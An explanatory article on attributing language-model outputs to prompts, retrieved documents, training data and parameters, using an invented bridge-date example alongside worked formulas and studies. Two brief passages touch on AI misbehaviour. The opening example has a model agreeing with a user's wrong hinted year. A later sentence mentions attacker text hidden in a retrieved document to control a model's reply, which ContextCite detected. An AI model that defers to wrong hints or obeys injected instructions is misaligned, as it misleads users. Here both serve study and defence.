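# Attributing language model outputs to prompts, retrieved context, training data and parameters

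## What it means to attribute a model's output to a source

Attributing a large language model's output means finding out what that output depends on, whether words in the input, documents, training examples or parts of the model itself. Several research fields took up this problem separately. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two of these fields use "attribution" for entirely separate techniques. Researchers in one field look for documents that support a statement, while those in the other look for training examples that influenced the model.

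In a hypothetical case, a visitor asks the assistant on a town's website when the old bridge opened. The software finds three documents in the town archive and passes them to a language model with the question. The model answers 1931, but the bridge opened in 1934. An archivist notices the error and asks where the wrong year came from.

The wrong year could have come from four places. The *prompt* is the visitor's question plus any instructions the town's developers put before it. Perhaps the visitor typed "it opened in 1931, didn't it?" and the model agreed. The *context* is the supporting text, here the three documents. One of them may contain a misprint, or the model may have garbled a correct one. The *training data* is the large body of text from which the developers built the model, and a web page in it may give the wrong year. The model's *parameters* are the numbers that training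 produced, and they may link this bridge to 1931 regardless of what the documents contain. Chance also plays a part, because most assistants pick their words partly at random.

The visitor's hint may have changed the model's answer, or the model might have answered 1931 without it. Agreement with a suggestion is not by itself evidence that the suggestion mattered, so *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to distinguish these two cases in their final answers.

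### How a model produces an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to other continuations. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

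The model calculates the probabilities using a large set of fixed numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. *Training* sets their values. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a formula called the *loss* measures the error. The loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The training program then computes the *gradient*, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter alone changed slightly. It shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more selective collection, such as instructions paired with good responses.

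The town's assistant also uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search step finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This does not change the model's parameters. Jurafsky and Martin note that anything a model learns from its input is lost when the conversation ends.

Developers can reduce the role of chance with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but identical prompts can still get different replies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

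The replies differed because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 replies matched. So the archivist should ask the question many times before concluding that a document caused the answer. If 1931 appears in one reply out of fifty, the sources can explain why that year had some probability, but chance determines which reply it appears in. Most attribution methods therefore score the probability of an output, which the next section gives as a formula.

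### Data and parameters lie on one path

An error can't be divided into percentages between the training data and the parameters, because the training data affects the answer only through the parameters. By the time the visitor asks about the bridge, the training text is no longer part of the system. If the developers erased every copy of it, the assistant would still give the same answers. If they retrained the model without the faulty web page, the answer might change, but only because the parameters came out different. Giving the data and the parameters separate shares of the error would therefore count the same influence twice.

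The path is easier to follow forwards than backwards. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training data directly alters the weights while a user's input does not, and that the finished parameters contain no links back to the texts behind them. The parameters also depend on the random starting values and the order of the examples, so Worledge and colleagues separate methods that average a document's effect over many training runs from methods that estimate its effect on one particular model. The archivist needs the second kind because the complaint is about one particular model.

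Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested experimentally how training data affects a model's parameters. They studied *induction heads*, small parts of a model that copy patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. They estimated which training samples contributed most to the formation of these heads, then retrained small models of 14 to 160 million parameters with at most 10% of the samples deleted or repeated. Deleting the samples with the highest estimated contribution delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating randomly chosen samples had almost no effect.

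That is good evidence that data affects behaviour through identifiable components, at least in small models. For models with one and seven billion parameters, Chen and colleagues inspected the high-scoring samples but did not retrain. The finding is weaker evidence that particular documents are responsible for a particular ability. The altered models eventually reached similar head scores, so the selected samples mostly affected how quickly the heads developed, and the heads themselves came from the training text as a whole.

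Induction heads also complicate the division between context and parameters. If the model copied 1931 from a retrieved document, it could do so only because training had given it a mechanism for copying. Removing the document would remove the year from the output, and disabling the mechanism might do the same. Because the copying required both, any percentage split between them depends on a convention for dividing a joint effect.

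### Causing a statement and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues call a source *contributive* if it helped cause the output, and *corroborative* if it supports what the output states. Two documents in the bridge case show that a source can be one without being the other. Document A, a newspaper report from 1934, was among the three that the search step retrieved. It reads: "The bridge, begun in 1931, opened to traffic on Saturday." Document B is a tourist leaflet with the line "Opened 1931". It is in the archive, but the search did not retrieve it and the developers never trained the model on it.

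Suppose that deleting document A from the input changes the model's answer to 1934. Then A is the contributive source of the original answer, even though it contradicts that answer, because the model took the year from A and attached it to the wrong event. B is the corroborative source. It supports the original answer word for word but did not influence it. B is also wrong, so corroboration is only as reliable as the documents searched. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with an example in which the model misreads a passage and no document supports its answer. A contributive search would find the misread passage, while a corroborative search might find nothing.

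A passage can also support an answer without contributing much to it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a documentation passage that correctly says a certain command works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. The passage supports the model's answer, but it may get a contributive score near zero, because the parameters can supply the same fact and deleting the passage changes little.

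Formally, attribution starts with a stretch of the output, *z*, and a collection of possible sources. A scoring rule *v*(*z*, *s*), called the *evaluator*, gives each source *s* a score, and the attributions are all the pairs (*z*, *s*) whose score reaches a chosen threshold. For corroborative attribution, the score is 1 if the source supports *z* and 0 otherwise. "Supports" can mean that the source contains the same words, that *z* fairly paraphrases part of it, or that *z* follows logically from it. This rule doesn't depend on the model, so the same documents would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

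A contributive rule always refers to a particular model. Worledge and colleagues compare that model with one trained on everything except *s*, either by measuring the change in loss on the original output or by checking whether the retrained model's own answer still supports the original. In their example, the question is the diameter of the moon and the output is "3,475 kilometers". If the retrained model answers "3,475,000 meters", the missing document was not contributive, because the claim is the same in other units. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document was contributive, because part of the claim is lost. The loss might change in both cases, so a change in loss alone does not show whether the meaning changed. Comparing meanings is closer to what the archivist wants to know, but existing methods have mostly used the loss, which is easier to estimate. Retraining a large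 model once per document is infeasible with either comparison.

The main definition restricts contributive sources to training data. An appendix extends it to the input, where a passage's contribution depends on what the model would have produced without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted this wider sense for retrieved documents. Citations that a model writes beside its own answer are meant to corroborate the answer, and may or may not also identify what caused the model to produce it.

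### Three techniques for three targets

Contributive methods exist for inputs, training data and *components*, which are internal parts such as neurons and attention heads. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the three research communities keep reinventing the same tools. All three communities score each item (a word, training example or component) for a single output, using perturbation, gradients or linear approximation.

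| | Input | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Delete a passage, run the model again | Delete an example, train the model again | Switch off or overwrite a component, run the model again |
| Gradients | Compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's numerical representation | Compare the gradient from a training example with the gradient from the output | Compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in a component's activity |
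| Linear approximation | Delete many random sets of passages, fit one weight per passage | Train on many random subsets, fit one weight per example | Switch off many random sets of components, fit one weight per component |

The resemblance between the columns is useful in practice, because a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. Deleting items one at a time, for example, misses interactions. If two passages both contain the year 1931, deleting either one changes nothing, so both appear to have no effect. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages an item's effect over all combinations of the others, addresses this in all three columns but requires a lot of computation in each. Zhang and colleagues also treat gaps in their survey as ideas to try. One gap was that second-order gradients, which track how the gradient itself changes, had been used for inputs and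 training data but not yet for components.

Attributions that share a technique can still mean different things. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a deletion describes the effect of a large one. If a passage has pushed the probability of "1931" to nearly 1, changing the passage slightly may do almost nothing, while deleting it could overturn the answer. Deleting a training example properly also takes far more compute than deleting a passage, because it requires a new training run rather than one more run of the model. The rows also overlap, since the usual way to fit a linear approximation is to perturb the source and record the results.

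Some methods do not fit the table. Zhang and colleagues concede several exceptions, including simulations of training and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable features. Methods that only look for resemblance are harder to place. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 ways of scoring training documents. Some use gradients, some use the model's internal states, and some measure only the overlap in wording between document and output, which involves no perturbation, gradient or fitted model.

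The framework also leaves out corroboration, because all its scores measure influence. It groups prompt and context together as "input features", although it matters whether an error came from the prompt or the retrieved context. It also treats training data and components as separate aspects of the model, which obscures how training data affects outputs through those components. Zhang and colleagues do call for research on how patterns in the data end up in neurons, and the induction-head experiments are an example.

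*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang and Dai, 2025) instead divides the field into four categories: the model, its structure, its training data and external data. It also separates methods that build in traceability beforehand from those that infer the source afterwards. This scheme covers the question of which model produced a text, which Zhang and colleagues leave out.

### Who needs to know

The most useful kind of attribution depends on what the person asking can do with the answer. A visitor who wants to verify the date needs only one or two trustworthy documents that corroborate it. The town's developers need to know what caused the output, since deleting the tourist leaflet would fix nothing. If they suspect the training data, Worledge and colleagues advise looking for documents that both corroborate the output and influenced it, because influence methods can flag documents unrelated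 to the output's content, and removing those may leave its meaning unchanged. The samples that mattered most for induction heads included XML markup and strings of repeated nonsense, which would not support a claim about a bridge's age.

The two kinds of attribution can also be used to check each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that caused it do not support it, as with document A. They found that giving a model the passages that caused its statements greatly improved its ability to verify them. Their method also consistently identified text that an attacker had hidden in a retrieved document to control the reply. A search for supporting documents could easily miss such text, since an instruction to the model need not support anything in the answer.

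Authors who want payment for the use of their work need attribution to meet a higher standard. Worledge and colleagues note that a payment scheme would have to return the same list each time it was run and include every major contributor, because leaving one out could have legal consequences. A person who has had personal data deleted under European privacy law needs similar completeness, because an empty list of contributing documents proves that the data no longer matters only if the method would have detected its influence. An auditor looking for memorised text needs both an exact match in the training data and evidence that the matching document influenced the output, because a common phrase can match thousands of pages that had little effect on the output.

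## The output as a conditional probability

A model can assign the same answer a probability of 0.9 when its context contains one document and 0.1 when it contains another. Attribution methods compare such probabilities, so they need notation that shows what each one depends on. Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the context, *y* the output and *θ* the parameters. Then p_θ(y | x, c) is the probability that a model with parameters θ produces y given the input x and c. The vertical bar means "given", and the expression is called a *conditional probability* because it holds under stated conditions.

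### From one token to a whole answer

The model only supplies probabilities for the next token. To get the probability of a whole answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it:

p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ(y₁ | x, c) × p_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the model behind the town's website splits "1931" into the tokens "19" and "31". If "19" has a probability of 0.98 and "31" has a probability of 0.60 after "19", then "1931" has a probability of 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588. Longer answers have more factors below 1, so any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, even if the model would make the same point nearly every time. Comparing two probabilities of the same answer is therefore more useful than looking at one alone.

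Most methods take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token. The unit is the *nat*. Adding 1 nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

Researchers append the finished answer y to the input and get all the factors from a single run, without generating y again. Each factor takes the earlier tokens of the original answer as given. If the answer continues "1931, the year the town hall burned down", the year is already in the input when the model predicts the later words. A document that supplied the year therefore gets a large score at "31" and perhaps almost none afterwards, even though the rest of the sentence followed from the year.

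### Where the parameters come from

The parameters are the result of a training procedure *A*, which takes the training data *D* and a random seed *r*:

θ = A(D, r)

The seed fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the procedure goes through the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a finished model as one random draw from a distribution that D determines. Putting the two formulas together gives the full dependence of the output on its sources:

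p(y | x, c, D, r) = p_θ(y | x, c), where θ = A(D, r)

As before, D affects the output only through θ.

Methods that average over many training runs can average either the probability of an answer or its logarithm. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a scheme for paying copyright owners, uses the logarithm. If one run gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the mean probability is 0.5, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.3. Averages can also hide an effect on how much predictions vary between runs. In a small curve-fitting problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between training runs.

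Some of these variables take much more computation to change than others. Changing x or c requires only one more run of the finished model. Overwriting part of θ also takes little computation, but the result is a model that no training run produced. Changing D or r requires training the model again, so researchers can usually measure the effect of a retrieved passage but have to estimate the effect of a training document.

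Comparisons that take little compute can still go wrong when the system includes a search step, because c then depends on x. If the archivist rewords the question about the bridge, the search may return different documents, and either change could explain a new answer. To measure the effect of the wording alone, the archivist has to keep the retrieved documents the same.

### With and without a source

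A source's effect on an output is the logarithm of a ratio:

effect of s = ln [ p(y | all sources) / p(y | all sources except s) ]

A positive effect means that the source made the output more probable, and zero means that it made no difference. Suppose that without the 1934 newspaper report, "19" has a probability of 0.97 and "31" a probability of 0.05. The report's effect on "1931" is then ln(0.98/0.97) + ln(0.60/0.05), or 0.01 + 2.48 = 2.49 nats. Nearly all of the effect is on the second token, because the model would very likely have named a year in the 1900s anyway and the report mainly affected which year it named.

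*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) divides the text before a token into a recent part and an older part. It proves that the log ratio of the token's probability with and without the older part equals the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the older part, given the recent part. This quantity from information theory measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. It is symmetric, so it does not establish that one caused the other. In attribution, the causal interpretation comes from the experiment, in which the researcher changes only the input. The proof also assumes that both probabilities come from one consistent distribution, which is only approximately true when a real model is given a shortened input.

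The word "without" is the harder part of the definition. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 existing explanation methods that simulate removing some input, and they differ partly in how they simulate it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that most models need a value for every input, so researchers must choose a convention for withholding information. The value or situation that stands in for the missing source is called the *baseline*.

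In the bridge case, there are at least three plausible baselines for the newspaper report. Suppose "1931" has a probability of 0.60 with the report in place. If the archivist deletes the report and leaves two documents, the probability falls to 0.05, an effect of 2.5 nats. If the search step fills the gap with its next result, which also mentions 1931, the probability might be 0.20 and the effect 1.1 nats. If the archivist instead corrects the report so that 1934 is the only year in it, the probability might drop to 0.01, an effect of 4.1 nats. The second effect is the relevant one for deciding whether to remove the report from the archive, because the search step would fill the gap in practice. The third is relevant for deciding whether to add a clarifying note to the report.

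Replacing single tokens is more awkward. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, compares six ways of removing part of the input. They include filling an image patch with black or gray, blurring it, replacing it with an average value, and blocking the model's attention to it. The paper objects to most of these methods because the replacement is itself a signal. The model still processes a black patch, for example, whereas blocking attention excludes the token entirely.

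Training can supply a natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask marker regularly stood for a position with no information during training. Ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, have no such marker. Padding tokens and all-zero inputs are unlike what they were trained on, so the output might change because the replacement is unusual rather than because the word is missing. One alternative, covered in the next section, is to average over the words that could have stood there.

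Attributing an output to training data also requires a baseline. Wang and colleagues compare the deployed model with one trained only on public domain data, so a copyright owner's effect is what their work adds to freely available text. A book that restates well-known facts could therefore have little effect on answers about those facts, even if the model learned them from the book.

### Two sources of the same fact

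In this invented example, a model can get the right answer from a passage in its context, from its training, or from both. "Training on the fact" means including every training document that states it. The table gives the probability of the right answer in each of the four conditions.

| | No training on the fact | Training on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| No passage in the context | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Passage in the context | 0.90 | 0.95 |

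The complete system gives the output a probability of 0.95. Removing only the passage lowers this to 0.80, a leave-one-out effect of ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 nats. Removing only the training lowers it to 0.90, an effect of ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 nats. Both effects are small, but removing the two sources together lowers the probability to 0.01, a joint effect of ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 nats. The two leave-one-out effects add up to about 5% of the joint effect.

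The missing 4.33 nats are the overlap, which either source can supply alone and which leave-one-out therefore gives to neither.

The Shapley value divides the overlap instead, by averaging over the orders in which someone could add the sources. If the passage comes first, it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.90, a gain of 4.50 nats, and the training then adds 0.05. If the training comes first, it adds 4.38 and the passage adds 0.17. The averages are:

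- passage: (4.50 + 0.17) / 2 = 2.34 nats
- training: (4.38 + 0.05) / 2 = 2.22 nats

The Shapley values sum to the joint effect, apart from rounding. The effects of the passage and the training differ by 0.12 nats under either method. With two sources, each Shapley value is the leave-one-out effect plus half the overlap, so the methods differ only in how they treat the 4.33 nats of overlap.

The leave-one-out pair is the right one for an engineer considering a deletion. Dropping the passage from this system would lower the answer's probability only slightly, and so would retraining without the fact, but the engineer should not infer that the same holds for doing both. The Shapley pair suits someone dividing credit or payment for the joint result. Its two values are close to equal because either source alone could have produced nearly the same result. Neither pair shows whether the model copied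 the answer from the passage or recalled it on a given occasion. Answering that requires different experiments, which a later section describes.

Shapley values alone can also fail to show whether either source is enough or the model needs both. If the table is changed so that the model needs both, the answer has a probability of 0.95 with the two sources and 0.01 in the other three conditions. Each source now has a Shapley value of 2.28 nats, almost the same as before, although removing either one would lower the probability to 0.01. The leave-one-out effects are 4.55 nats each and add up to twice the joint effect.

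Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If the probability with neither source were 0.001 instead of 0.01, both Shapley values in the original example would rise by 1.15 nats, while the leave-one-out effects would not change. The apparent size of an effect also depends on which output is measured. Removing the passage lowers the probability of the right answer by a sixth, but it raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.20. For a hospital or a court, a fourfold increase in errors is probably a more relevant description of this effect than "0.17 nats".

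Anyone with access to the finished model can measure the 0.95 and the 0.80, but the other two numbers require a second model trained without the fact. A developer will therefore often have only the first two, which make the passage look unimportant.

For more than two sources, write v(S) for the log-probability of the output when only the sources in the set S are present. The Shapley value of source i among n sources is

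φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because no other satisfies four conditions at once. The values add up to the total, interchangeable sources get equal values, a source that never changes anything gets zero, and the values for two combined scoring rules are the sums of the separate values.

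In one test, they fine-tuned a language model with 410 million parameters on different combinations of five collections, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia and the proceedings of the European Parliament. When the target text was a medical abstract, the medical abstracts had the highest value and the parliamentary proceedings had a negative one. That ranking is sensible, but five sources already have 32 subsets, and a web-scale corpus has far too many to train a model on each.

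Overlap of this kind is common in ordinary documents, where the same number may appear in both a chart and a sentence. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions that four models had answered correctly about documents that repeated the relevant fact. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when the team masked the location that the benchmark lists as the source, but became wrong when it masked every known copy. Masking one location tests whether that location was necessary, while masking all of them tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither test reveals which copy the model read, as Yuan and colleagues stress.

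### Models that add up their sources

Some systems compute the output probability as a sum with one term per source, so each source's share is its term divided by the total.

The original retrieval-augmented generation model is one of them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a *retriever*, which gives each document a probability of being the relevant one, with a *generator*, which reads the question beside one document at a time. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the top few documents:

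p(y | x) ≈ Σₖ p(cₖ | x) × p_θ(y | x, cₖ)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that document k was the one behind the answer, which statisticians call the *posterior*:

p(cₖ | x, y) = p(cₖ | x) × p_θ(y | x, cₖ) / p(y | x)

Suppose the retriever gives the three bridge documents weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator gives "1931" a probability of 0.60 with the first, 0.10 with the second and 0.05 with the third. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.30, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.34. The first document's share of the answer is 0.30/0.34, or 88%, and the others have 9% and 3%. These shares can be calculated without deleting any documents or running the model again.

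The other version of the model can draw on a different document for every token, so the shares change as the text goes on. Lewis and colleagues had it write a quiz clue for the answer "Hemingway" using five documents. The document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a high posterior when the model produced "Sun", and another document dominated at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. The posterior flattened after the first token of each title. The researchers suspected that the parameters were enough to complete the titles, so they gave the opening words to the generator's original model without any documents, and it completed both.

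The documents' shares add up to 100% even if the model would have produced the token with no document at all, so they leave no credit for the parameters. When the token is equally probable given every document, the generator's factors cancel and each document's share equals its initial retriever weight. On one set of questions, the model was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, and Bayes' rule would still have credited all of those answers to documents.

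Swapping the documents gives better evidence that they matter. Lewis and colleagues asked a model who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave it Wikipedia from one date or the other and left its parameters unchanged. With Wikipedia from the matching year, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With Wikipedia from the wrong year, accuracy fell to 12% or lower.

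The nearest-neighbour language model does set aside a share for the parameters. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a finished model over a text collection and stored its internal representation at every position, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the 1,024 stored positions most similar to the current one and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution, with closer positions counting for more. It then mixes this with the model's own distribution:

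p(y | x) = λ × p_neighbours(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_θ(y | x)

The developers tune the weight λ, and 0.25 worked best on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. If the neighbours give a token a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.1, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Retrieval accounts for 0.200 of that, or 73%. The retrieval term is a sum over neighbours, so an auditor could divide the 73% among individual positions in the stored text.

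This is retrieval's share of the mixture as it stands. Removing retrieval would have a somewhat different effect, lowering the token's probability by 64%, to the 0.1 that the model alone gives it. The share also depends on λ. When Khandelwal and colleagues applied a model trained on Wikipedia to books, the best weight was 0.65, which would raise retrieval's share to 94% with the same two token probabilities.

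The stored text can also be the model's own training data. In that case, the 73% is only the share that came through retrieval, and the same document may have contributed to the other 27% through training. The two routes can be surprisingly interchangeable. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of 3 billion predicted unseen text better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

A system that concatenates its passages, as the town's assistant does, loses this property. It places all the passages in one input and runs the model once, and the model's layers mix information from every passage before producing any probability. No passage has its own weight or a separate term to divide by the total. Suppose one passage gives 1931 as the year work began, and another puts the opening three years later. The model can work out 1934 only from the two together, so no part of the probability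 belongs to either passage alone. Developers could restore exact shares by running each passage separately and mixing the results, but the system could then no longer combine the two passages.

### Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability

Some researchers try to divide responsibility between prompts and models by comparing error rates across many prompts and models, rather than by examining individual outputs. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) does this for *hallucinations*, which are fluent statements that are false, inconsistent or made up. It tests five open models with five styles of prompt: bare questions, questions with worked examples, questions with detailed instructions, questions with a request to reason step by step, and deliberately vague or misleading prompts.

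Write H(i, j) for the share of hallucinated answers with prompt style i and model j. With n prompt styles and m models, the two main measures are average distances from a mean:

Prompt Sensitivity of model j = (1/n) Σᵢ | H(i, j) − model j's mean rate |

Model Variability for prompt i = (1/m) Σⱼ | H(i, j) − prompt i's mean rate |

A Prompt Sensitivity of 0.09 means that a model's hallucination rate under a given style is typically 9 percentage points away from its own average. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a score high if it is above the median and low if it is below. They label a model's hallucinations "prompt-dominant" when sensitivity is high and variability is low, "model-dominant" when the reverse is true, and "mixed-origin" when both are high. They leave the hallucinations unclassified when both scores are low.

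Vague or misleading prompts led to hallucinations in 38.3% of answers, compared with 18.1% for step-by-step prompts. The median Prompt Sensitivity was 0.079, and the median Model Variability was 0.057. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the median rule to the published scores.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Prompt Sensitivity | Model Variability | Published label | Label under the rule |
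|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin | On both medians |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin | Unclassified |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant | Model-dominant |

The difference between prompt styles is large enough to matter to users, but one of the misleading prompts supplied a wrong answer ("the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva"), so the 38.3% reflects more than vagueness. The labels are much less reliable. Mistral's is wrong by the paper's own rule. A more serious problem is that the formula for Model Variability gives one number per prompt, by comparing models, while the published table has one number per model, so it is unclear what the table's numbers measure.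 A median cutoff also guarantees that some models will count as highly sensitive, however small the differences between them.

Other parts of the paper conflict. It reports hallucination rates for GPT-4 but lists GPT-4 among the models its experiments left out. It also attributes large reductions in hallucination to step-by-step prompts in one place and describes the differences between prompt styles as small in another.

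Anh-Hoang and colleagues add a probability model meant to separate prompt effects, model effects and interactions. An *interaction* occurs when a prompt affects one model differently from another. Their equation 9 assumes conditional independence and multiplies two rates:

P(H | P, M) ≈ P(H | P) × P(H | M)

Here H is a hallucination, P the prompt and M the model. In the published results, vague prompts have the highest hallucination rate of any prompt style (38.3%), and LLaMA 2 has the highest of any model (31.3%). For the two together, the equation predicts hallucinations in 12% of answers, which is implausibly low because it is below the average for step-by-step prompts.

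The equation omits a division by the base rate P(H). If prompts and models are independent of each other, both overall and among the hallucinated answers, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | P, M) = P(H | P) × P(H | M) / P(H)

The five models average 27.1%, and dividing by that gives a more believable 44%. But even the corrected version can give a probability above 1. With two rates of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.5, it gives 1.28, which means the independence assumptions can't hold for those rates.

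Equation 10 is supposed to capture interactions:

P(H | P, M) = α P(H | P) + β P(H | M) + γ P(H | P, M)

The last term on the right is γ times the quantity on the left. If γ ≠ 1, solving for that quantity gives P(H | P, M) = [α P(H | P) + β P(H | M)] / (1 − γ), a weighted sum of a prompt effect and a model effect with no interaction term. Setting γ to 1 and both α and β to 0 fits any data perfectly. So a large γ is not evidence of a joint effect, although the paper treats it as such.

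The paper's Joint Attribution Score comes closer. For every pair of prompt and model, it multiplies the result's difference from the model's mean by its difference from the prompt's mean, then averages and rescales the products. On a complete grid, the separate prompt and model effects cancel, leaving the average squared interaction. This is a valid measure of how large the interactions are. But because squares can't be negative, the score is positive whether a combination increases or reduces hallucinations. The paper is therefore wrong to treat a positive score as a sign of amplification.

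A sounder formula appears later in the same paper. It puts the expected hallucination rate on a scale where effects can add without leaving the range from 0 to 1, and gives each model, each prompt and each pair its own term:

expected rate = logit⁻¹(αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ)

In this equation, i is the model and j is the prompt. The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and γᵢⱼ is positive when a model and prompt do worse together than expected from their separate effects. Researchers need to run every pair repeatedly to distinguish γᵢⱼ from chance.

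In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each combination of model and prompt. Models accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, prompts for 36%, interactions between the two for 12% and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, models accounted for 51%, repeated sampling for 34% and prompts for only 4%, which is unsurprising because the prompts hardly mentioned quantity.

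Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, made the same kind of division with nine models, 497 prompts and five responses to each. Their score predicts how much an average user would like a response. The prompt accounted for 44% of the variance in that score, the model for 7%, the interaction between prompt and model for 24% and repeated sampling for 25%. Because repeated sampling adds so much noise, a single response is a poor guide to which model suits a prompt. They estimated the reliability of one response at 0.48, where 1 means no noise, and calculated that averaging five would raise it to 0.82.

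The model's share is 41% in one study and 7% in the other largely because the researchers varied different things. Haase and colleagues reworded a single task, while Fradkin and colleagues used hundreds of unrelated questions, and every model does better on some of these than on others. The two studies also scored different qualities. A variance share describes a particular collection of prompts and models, so it doesn't apply to a single answer. If prompts explain 36% of the variance in a study, that doesn't make the visitor's wording 36% responsible for the wrong date of the bridge.

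## Scoring the words of the prompt

Suppose the visitor typed "The old bridge opened in 1931, didn't it?" To find out whether the hint affected the answer, the archivist needs a score for each token of the prompt. Researchers compute these scores by deleting or replacing the token, by taking the gradient of the output with respect to it, or by averaging over the tokens that could have appeared there. Each method compares the actual prompt with a different alternative, so one word can get three different scores.

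### Deleting and replacing words

Deleting tokens one at a time takes one extra run of the model per token, and the archivist only needs to see the output's probabilities. But deletion can leave a sentence few people would write, such as "The old bridge opened in, didn't it?", and the probability of "1931" may fall partly because the model handles broken sentences badly. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, made this objection to methods that replace a word with zeros.

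Replacing a word with a plausible substitute keeps the prompt grammatical. ReAGent, a method for models that generate text, gets its substitutes from a second language model. But if "1934" replaces "1931", both years give the model a hint, and the score measures only the difference between their effects.

Tokens can also be too small to score one by one. If the model splits "1931" into "19" and "31", deleting either token leaves part of the date in the prompt. Removing the whole phrase then makes more sense, just as researchers remove whole passages from the context.

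### Following gradients

A token's gradient measures how sensitive the output's score is to small changes in the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every token in the prompt.

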